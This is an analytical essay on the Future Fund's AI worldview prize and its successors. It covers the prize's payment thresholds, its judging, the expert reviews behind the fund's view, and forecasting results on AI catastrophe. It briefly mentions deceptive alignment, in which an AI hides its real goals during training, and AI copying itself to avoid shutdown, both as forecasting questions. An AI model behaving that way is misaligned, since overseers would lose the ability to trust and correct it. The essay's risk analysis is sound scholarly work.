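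Cotton-Barratt suggested setting the total prize money by the size of the combined update, then dividing it among the essays that caused it. This seems better than either the thresholds or a flat price per bit, because it keeps most of the money for big changes and stops authors from gaining by splitting an argument into several posts or by happening to be the one to cross a threshold. It would still pay nothing for two good essays whose updates cancelled out.

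### Whether sceptics earned more

Neither the fund nor its critics published the prize money offered per bit, but it can easily be calculated from the thresholds. The table starts from Beckstead's 15% credence in a catastrophe from loss of control.

| New credence | Prize | Bits of evidence needed | Pay per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $500,000 | 1.23 | $407,000 |
| 35% | $500,000 | 1.61 | $311,000 |
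| 3% | $1.5 million | 2.51 | $597,000 |
| 75% | $1.5 million | 4.09 | $367,000 |

The fund offered more per bit of change in log-odds for downward moves than for upward ones at both prize levels. Equal rates would have required upper thresholds of about 29% and 50% instead of 35% and 75%. The fund also offered more for downward moves on the question about AGI by 2043, with about $427,000 per bit for reaching 10% and $292,000 for reaching 45%.

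Beckstead should also have thought he was more likely to reach the lower thresholds first. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes the rule that a rational person's expected future belief equals their present one. If Beckstead moved gradually from 15% until he hit either 7% or 35%, he would have to reach 7% first about 71% of the time for his average belief to stay at 15%. For 3% and 75%, the figure is 83%.

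Cotton-Barratt's way of valuing updates makes the tilt look even larger. For a fund that divides its budget in proportion to its credence, with logarithmic returns, moving from 15% to 35% is worth about four times as much as moving to 7%. Moving from 15% to 75% is worth about eleven times as much as moving to 3%. The Future Fund offered the same prize for both moves in each pair.

The schedule favoured people who thought the risk was overstated, at least per unit of evidence. They did not necessarily have the easier task, because evidence may be easier to find on one side than on the other. Greg Colbourn thought existing writing already justified a figure above 35% and probably above 75%. If Colbourn was right, the evidence for a higher figure was plentiful, and a smaller payment per bit of evidence would hardly have mattered. The 71% figure also starts from Beckstead's own 15%, and someone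 with Colbourn's views would have expected him to move up. The imbalance was probably an accident of choosing round numbers near half and double the current credence.

### Arguments that could not win

Michael Dickens called the prize an excellent idea but noticed a gap within hours. The announcement had raised the possibility that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem, but proving this would not move any of the three probabilities. Showing that another cause deserved the money more would not move them either.

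Dickens thought arguments about cost might be the easiest way to change the fund's priorities. Raising the estimated cost of solving the problem tenfold would make work on AI about a tenth as cost-effective, as would lowering the estimated risk from 15% to 1.5%, and Dickens guessed that the cost estimate would be much easier to shift. An argument that lowered the risk estimate that far could win $1.5 million, but the prize set no threshold for changes to the cost estimate.

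A reader called weeatquince, who made much the same point before noticing Dickens's comment, listed other arguments that the contest seemed to exclude. One was that most of the danger might come through a war between great powers, so preventing war should come first. Others were that long-range forecasts might be too unreliable to carry much weight in decisions, and that the fund's concern for the far future might be mistaken. weeatquince feared that without such arguments the contest would disappoint the fund, which would then not run another.

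Some arguments about tractability could have reached a threshold, but the direction in which they moved the credence would not have shown whether to spend more or less on safety. A convincing proof that nobody can make advanced AI safe might have pushed the credence in catastrophe past 35%, yet the sensible response might still have been to spend less on technical safety research. A cheap and effective safety method would have lowered the credence while making grants to spread that method more attractive.

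David Johnston made the related point that people can give the same probability for different reasons. One person might put a 50% chance on AI disempowering humanity because they have no idea and treat the two outcomes as equally likely. Another might give 50% to a specific theory that more capable AI leads to doom unless it is very well aligned. The second view has clear strategic consequences, such as halting AI development until people understand it better, while the first has almost none. Johnston wanted the fund to reward big changes in strategy but admitted they would be hard to specify in advance.

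The table also had no question on the concentration of power, a danger Noah Scales wanted to write about. Grant Fleming thought a good case for later AGI was that current methods lack some critical component that researchers are neglecting. Making that case would mean naming the component, and the fund might then disqualify the essay under its rule against publishing dangerous information, because it could help people build AGI. Entrants could submit sensitive work privately, which probably answers much of this objection.

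Beckstead told Dickens that the team had started with something it could "communicate and judge relatively cleanly". Dickens had already granted that winning criteria for the other arguments would be harder to write. A reader called howdoyousay?, who worked in the field, still doubted that lowering the risk estimate from 15% to 7% would make the fund stop looking for solutions, and thought new AI capabilities would soon make any estimate outdated. They wanted the money to attract ideas for governing AI, especially from people with experience in areas such as arms control. philgoetz, writing more harshly after FTX collapsed, thought the whole field of AI safety rested on a mistaken wish for certainty and control, and that the fund only wanted "help tweaking its Gantt chart".

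The guaranteed prizes left a little room for such work, since they were for analyses that most informed the fund's "overall perspective on these issues". An essay on arms control might have won $50,000 if the judges read "these issues" broadly. But the fund offered its largest sums for two of the possibilities it took seriously and almost nothing for the possibility that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. This seems the strongest of the three complaints about the rule.

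The successor contest fixed some of these problems. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered six fixed prizes totalling $225,000 and set no thresholds. Even if no estimate moved, an essay could earn credit by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, clarifying a concept, or identifying a crux (a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed). The judges gave a third of the weight to clarifying concepts. Essays still had to address either AGI by 2043 or the risk from losing control of it, so most of the excluded topics stayed excluded. Open Philanthropy also still rewarded disagreement, giving a separate $75,000 for what it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

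### Forecasting or solving the problem

Emrik feared that the contest would draw people away from making AI safe, and objected to its subject as well as its payments. In *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, posted five days before the fund's team resigned, Emrik argued that researchers do best when they work on what they judge most useful, and that a very large reward for one narrow task can override that judgment. Emrik also suspected that forecasting reaches diminishing returns sooner than work on solutions, and that people who work on solutions learn a good deal about the odds, more than forecasters learn about solutions.

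The rules did not strictly require forecasting. As Emrik acknowledged, a working and affordable solution to the alignment problem would have lowered the fund's estimate of the risk, so its inventor might have won a threshold prize. But three months was very little time to find one, and most readers of the announcement would have taken it as a call for forecasts.

Misha Yagudin replied that the information was unusually valuable to this funder. If someone won the largest prize by showing that the risk was very high, the fund might decide to work almost exclusively on AI, which could do more good than the research entrants would otherwise have done. Emrik agreed, and said that the facts of a specific case would usually outweigh general arguments like those in the post. Sempere added that forecasting helps establish whether AI safety should be a priority at all. Emrik then narrowed the claim,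 saying that forecasting is wasteful for people whose estimates already favour direct work and who are unlikely to see evidence that would change this, and that the Future Fund might not have been in that position.

Yagudin's reply seems right about the fund but less convincing about the entrants, since only a few essays could have had that effect. A wider version of the argument came up again on the EA Forum in 2026, in a dispute over whether to keep funding forecasting at all. In *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that its impact had fallen far short of his hopes, but maintained that it had informed important decisions he could not discuss publicly.

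## How far an essay should move a funder

The fund expected to engage with a winning essay only after others had noticed it, and probably to talk to the author before changing its mind. Beckstead and colleagues said they did not know what would shift their views substantially, but they liked valid arguments that examined every premise, and authors who put numbers on their beliefs. They also thought a few technical experts might persuade them by reaching quite different conclusions, particularly if those experts were comfortable with subjective probability and could explain the errors in the best work the fund cited.

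### Cruxes the entrants could not find

Oliver Habryka, the first reader to answer Beckstead's call for criticism, started writing a case that the risk was high but felt stuck because he did not know which beliefs the fund's view depended on. Beckstead had probably read most of the same arguments, so Habryka guessed that they disagreed because of some other belief, which he could not address without knowing what it was. Yonatan Cale thought changing the fund's mind might take several rounds of discussion, and asked where Beckstead disagreed with Nate Soares's essay on the many separate routes by which AI could end in ruin.

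Michael St. Jules wondered whether this mattered so much. When Zach Stein-Perlman said there were decisive reasons for a higher estimate, St. Jules asked why those reasons would not persuade Beckstead anyway. Stein-Perlman thought they could, but only with a lot of work, because the author would have to anticipate and answer every possible objection.

In his reply to Habryka, Beckstead pointed to Joe Carlsmith's report. He said he would probably update if someone convinced him that its premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities. He would also consider a different set of propositions if the author assigned them probabilities and showed how they led to a conclusion.

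*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) restates the original figures. Carlsmith gave 65% to people being able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build it, and 40% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use. He then gave 65% to some of those misaligned systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% to this growing until it permanently disempowers humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%.

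Beckstead's risk question already assumed AGI by 2070, so Carlsmith's first premise can be dropped, which leaves a risk of about 8%. That is close to the 7% that would have won $500,000, but Beckstead's own figure was 15%. He had called Carlsmith's total "perhaps somewhat low", but getting from 8% to 15% requires a large change somewhere, such as raising the figure for alignment difficulty from 40% to 76%. Carlsmith's own total had roughly doubled by 2022, which could account for the gap, but an entrant would still have needed to know which premises had changed. Entrants could learn from the pointer to Carlsmith what form of argument Beckstead would accept, but not where he disagreed.

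Multiplying premises also made it easier to argue for a low risk. Cutting any one premise to slightly less than half its value lowers 15% to 7%. Reaching 35% means multiplying the product by 2.33, and raising a single premise can do that only if it starts below about 43%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Greg Colbourn suggested that optimists tend to reason as if several things must all go wrong, while pessimists see several separate failures that would each be enough. Someone who agreed with Soares would have had to replace Carlsmith's structure, which Beckstead allowed but which takes more work than correcting a number.

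### The expert reviews

Beckstead's timelines drew heavily on Open Philanthropy reports, several of which Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside experts to review. Holden Karnofsky wrote that he still believed this century was especially important after the reviews, and that he believed it more strongly after examining the subject in detail. A commenter called nostalgebraist read the same reviews, found many of them strongly critical, and wanted the Future Fund to explain why the reviews had not changed its views.

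Three of the reviews concerned Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors", which estimates the chance of AGI from very general considerations before looking at detailed models of the technology. Beckstead had cited the report's central estimate of an 8% chance by 2036. Hajek and Strasser thought the precision of Davidson's final probability hid vague inputs and arbitrary choices, and that a wide range or an explicitly imprecise probability would suit the evidence better. Halpern found the estimate about as reasonable as any other single number, but he was uncomfortable with trying to give a single number and had serious concerns about how the report handled change over time.

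Hanson worried that the framework left out too much. If the real chance of AGI is concentrated around some later date but falls steadily from the start in the model, the model will be most wrong about the earliest dates, and the report's main results were about those dates.

Davidson had also written a report on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth. Five reviewers read the final version. Two of them found little to dispute. They were the forecaster Ege Erdil and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was working at the Future Fund by the time of the prize. The other three were academic economists. Ben Jones thought 30% annual growth by 2100 was very unlikely, and Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". Paul Gaggl accepted that very fast growth was possible but doubted that it could last. According to nostalgebraist, reviewers of Ajeya Cotra's report,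 which forecasts AI from estimates of the computing power it would need, were mostly less critical.

nostalgebraist argued that the small effect of these reviews would discourage entrants. An expert deciding whether to spend weeks on an essay would see that earlier critics had tried something similar and failed, but not why. The dismissive experts the fund hoped to attract would be the hardest to attract, since they probably thought poorly of its reasoning and disagreed with it on many points. nostalgebraist also strongly objected to some of the reports' methods and was less inclined to enter because the disagreement was so wide. If others felt the same, the contest would mostly attract people who already agreed with much of the fund's approach.

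Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review, and asked what further explanation nostalgebraist wanted. He thought nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound harsher than they were. The quoted criticisms of his first report were about precision and the use of a single probability, and did not claim that the estimate was too high or that people should worry less. Halpern had called that report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. Davidson agreed that Jones and Vollrath thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but Jones had also praised the report as balanced and clear. Davidson found the reviews useful because they made it less likely that he had missed a major consideration, even where experts still disagreed.

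Colbourn sided with Davidson and found none of the quotations very strong. But nostalgebraist's test was whether someone who accepted a review would still use the report to make decisions as Karnofsky and Beckstead did. Someone who accepts that no single probability is justified would not use it that way. Davidson is right that this criticism doesn't push the estimate up or down, so the prize could hardly have rewarded it, because replacing 20% with a vague range would not cross any of the prize's thresholds. The economists could also have been right about growth without changing the fund's timelines, because the fund let entrants make their own assumptions about how large a boom full automation would bring.

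Davidson's responses did not fully meet nostalgebraist's request either. They explained why Davidson was unmoved, and Beckstead may have had other reasons.

### What a funder can expect of its own beliefs

Colbourn suspected that Beckstead already had all the information he needed and was reluctant to accept a frightening number, partly because a prestigious philanthropy leans towards cautious views. If Beckstead had agreed, he should have raised his estimate at once. Someone who expects good arguments to raise their credence from 15% to 20% on average has reason to be at 20% now.

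The fund could still expect to change its mind a great deal, as long as the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, averaged out. If Beckstead saw a 10% chance that the contest would raise his credence to 35%, the other 90% of cases would have to leave him at about 12.8% for the average to stay at 15%. A contest that failed to produce a persuasive case for higher risk should therefore have lowered his credence slightly.

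How much he could learn from such a failure depends on whether a good argument would have reached him if one existed. Entrants did not know his cruxes, had three months to write, and their essays might go unread, so they could easily have failed even if a good argument existed. This supports Cale's worry that the fund would read too much into the lack of a winner.

Nobody in the thread worked out how likely a large move could be, but the same principle limits the probability. Let *p* be Beckstead's own probability that his credence will ever reach 35%. His average future credence would be at least 35% times *p*, even if it fell to zero in every other case, and it cannot exceed his present 15%. So *p* is at most 15/35, or about 43%. For reaching 75%, the limit is 15/75, or 20%. For a fall to 7%, his credence that there will be no catastrophe would have to rise from 85% to 93%, so the limit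 is 0.85/0.93, or about 91%.

These upper limits cover all the evidence Beckstead would ever see, including what happened after AGI arrived, so the chances for a three-month essay contest were surely much smaller. They also apply only to his own expectations. A reader who thought he was badly wrong could reasonably expect him to move further.

### Who should judge

Guy Raveh thought it strange to put such a large prize on changing one person's views when the fund could have sought arguments that would persuade many people. Raveh assumed that Beckstead did not control all of the fund's money, in which case entrants should also have been trying to convince the other managers and trustees. The fund wanted to correct its own beliefs, which partly justifies the choice. But an essay written for one reader may succeed by exploiting that reader's habits of thought, and the fund would have had trouble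 noticing this itself.

The philosopher David Thorstad asked for some judges who worried less about AI than a typical effective altruist. He thought opinion in the movement clustered around views that many outsiders did not share, and that people struggle to evaluate views very different from their own. He suggested putting a less worried superforecaster on the judging panel.

The fund also relied on its community to choose what it read. Geoffrey Miller thought votes and comments on the forums would help the judges find good entries, because many experts spent time there. Raveh replied that those experts already shared the fund's views or were even more pessimistic, so their votes would add a large bias.

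The commenter Finngoeslong wanted the fund to promise that someone would look at every entry, even if an intern only skimmed it for ten minutes. The commenter said that in a recent Open Philanthropy competition, half the winners had attracted almost no votes or discussion, and the judges found them only because they had committed to reading everything.

The superforecaster panel was meant to check the fund's own judging, but readers disagreed about whether it would reassure anyone. A commenter called rgb saw it as a credible sign of good faith but feared that outsiders would think the fund had invented the word "superforecaster". Raveh thought the idea itself would put outsiders off, and doubted that anyone could be predictably good at reasoning under uncertainty in a field they did not know.

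Later evidence partly supports both of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran the contest closest to a rerun of the prize, keeping the Future Fund's questions about AGI by 2043 and misalignment risk. It defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs.

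The new rules addressed several complaints about the old prize. A panel would screen every submission and pass all good-faith entries to the judges. Anything published from the Future Fund's launch date to the end of May 2023 was eligible, so people who had started early had more than eight months. The judges remained anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs, but Open Philanthropy published the range of their views, from about 10% to 45% on AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% on catastrophe. Because the judges' views varied so widely, it was hard to know which direction of argument would be new to them.

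Thorstad objected again because all the judges were still Open Philanthropy employees. He said foundations usually fill most of a scientific prize panel with outside experts, and warned that a homogeneous group tends to reinforce its own opinions. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the concern about groupthink and had considered outside judges, but decided against them because the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. Another commenter added that an outside judge might reward arguments the funder did not find convincing at all. Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that actually are.

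Both sides have a point, because the funder will make the grants, but the contest is also supposed to find the funder's errors. Another participant in the discussion suggested that Open Philanthropy commit to acting on the judgment of a diverse group. That would remove the conflict, though it would also give the group some control over how the money is spent.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and to one arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly become both more capable and misaligned. Other winners argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals during training, is less than 1% likely by default, and that AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential risk. Bates's survey-based essay won a third prize. The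 remaining winning essay, by Zach Freitas-Groff, used historical reference classes to estimate the risk. A commenter called zdgroff had proposed this project under the Future Fund's announcement within hours of the launch.

Most of the winners were more sceptical than the judges. A reader took this as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried, but Schukraft said the entries had not collectively moved the judges "a ton". He did not find the sceptical slant surprising, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own view. They also liked some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. An essay could therefore win $50,000 without shifting the judges' views by nearly as much as the Future Fund's thresholds required.

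### Experts and superforecasters who argued for months

Open Philanthropy gave its separate $75,000 award to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar reports that in their final forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers paid participants for persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts, so, like the prize, the tournament offered money for changing minds.

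Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, particularly when nobody will be able to check a forecast for decades. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave more practical reasons. One wrote that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted live calls to explore disagreements.

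A smaller study removed many of these obstacles. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, held video calls and searched for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

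| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Each figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The larger move, from 25% to 20%, is about 0.4 bits, a third of what an entrant needed to move Beckstead from 15% to 7%. Outside events also contributed a good deal to it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

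Habryka and Cale had asked for roughly the chance these participants got to find out what the other side believed and why. The results suggest that publishing the fund's cruxes would have produced better-aimed essays, but not necessarily winners. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether evaluators would discover before 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and even resolving that would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which are mostly what an essay can offer. The comparison with Beckstead is imperfect, though, because a funder that invites criticism may be more open than people defending a position.

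### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment also asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. The Future Fund started this project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed, with a contract of $231,000. The reviews show what these superforecasters thought of the argument Beckstead relied on, but the group was not the prize's jury and did not review the contest entries.

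| Premise | Carlsmith's original report | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, but they gave a lower overall risk, mainly because they doubted that misaligned AI would disempower humanity. An essay proving that alignment is difficult would not have addressed this disagreement.

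In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The 40% is almost exactly what Beckstead's curve implies. The 6% is less than half his figure and already below the 7% prize threshold. If the contest's jury had started from a similar view, a sceptical essay could not have moved its estimate from above the threshold to below it. The jury was supposed to find entrants who would have won if the superforecasters had been running the contest, but the rules did not specify what this meant for jurors who already agreed with the entrant.

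*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that another group of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. They were surveyed after the persuasion tournament, using nearly the same definition of AGI as the prize. Differences in definition may explain some of the gap between 13% and 40%, as may the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the months between the two forecasts. Still, a jury's verdict could have depended heavily on which superforecasters were asked and when.

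Carlsmith updated somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. Their written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. Still, he reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him at least somewhat less confident. A less surprising result calls for a smaller adjustment, and he thought he would have expected lower numbers anyway.

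### Credences in 2026

In February 2026, before a summit, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Beckstead's 15% was for a somewhat different event. He assumed AGI by 2070 and counted only catastrophes from loss of control, but he also included futures that merely wasted most of humanity's potential.

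The difference on timelines is much larger. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, while the median respondent gave it an even chance by 2033, and 73% of respondents gave it at least an even chance by 2035. Respondents were judging when AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. The organisers had invited people who already took these risks seriously, and one critic estimated that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. Even so, an entrant who had persuaded Beckstead to adopt the median respondent's timeline in 2022 would have passed the 45% threshold and qualified for $500,000.
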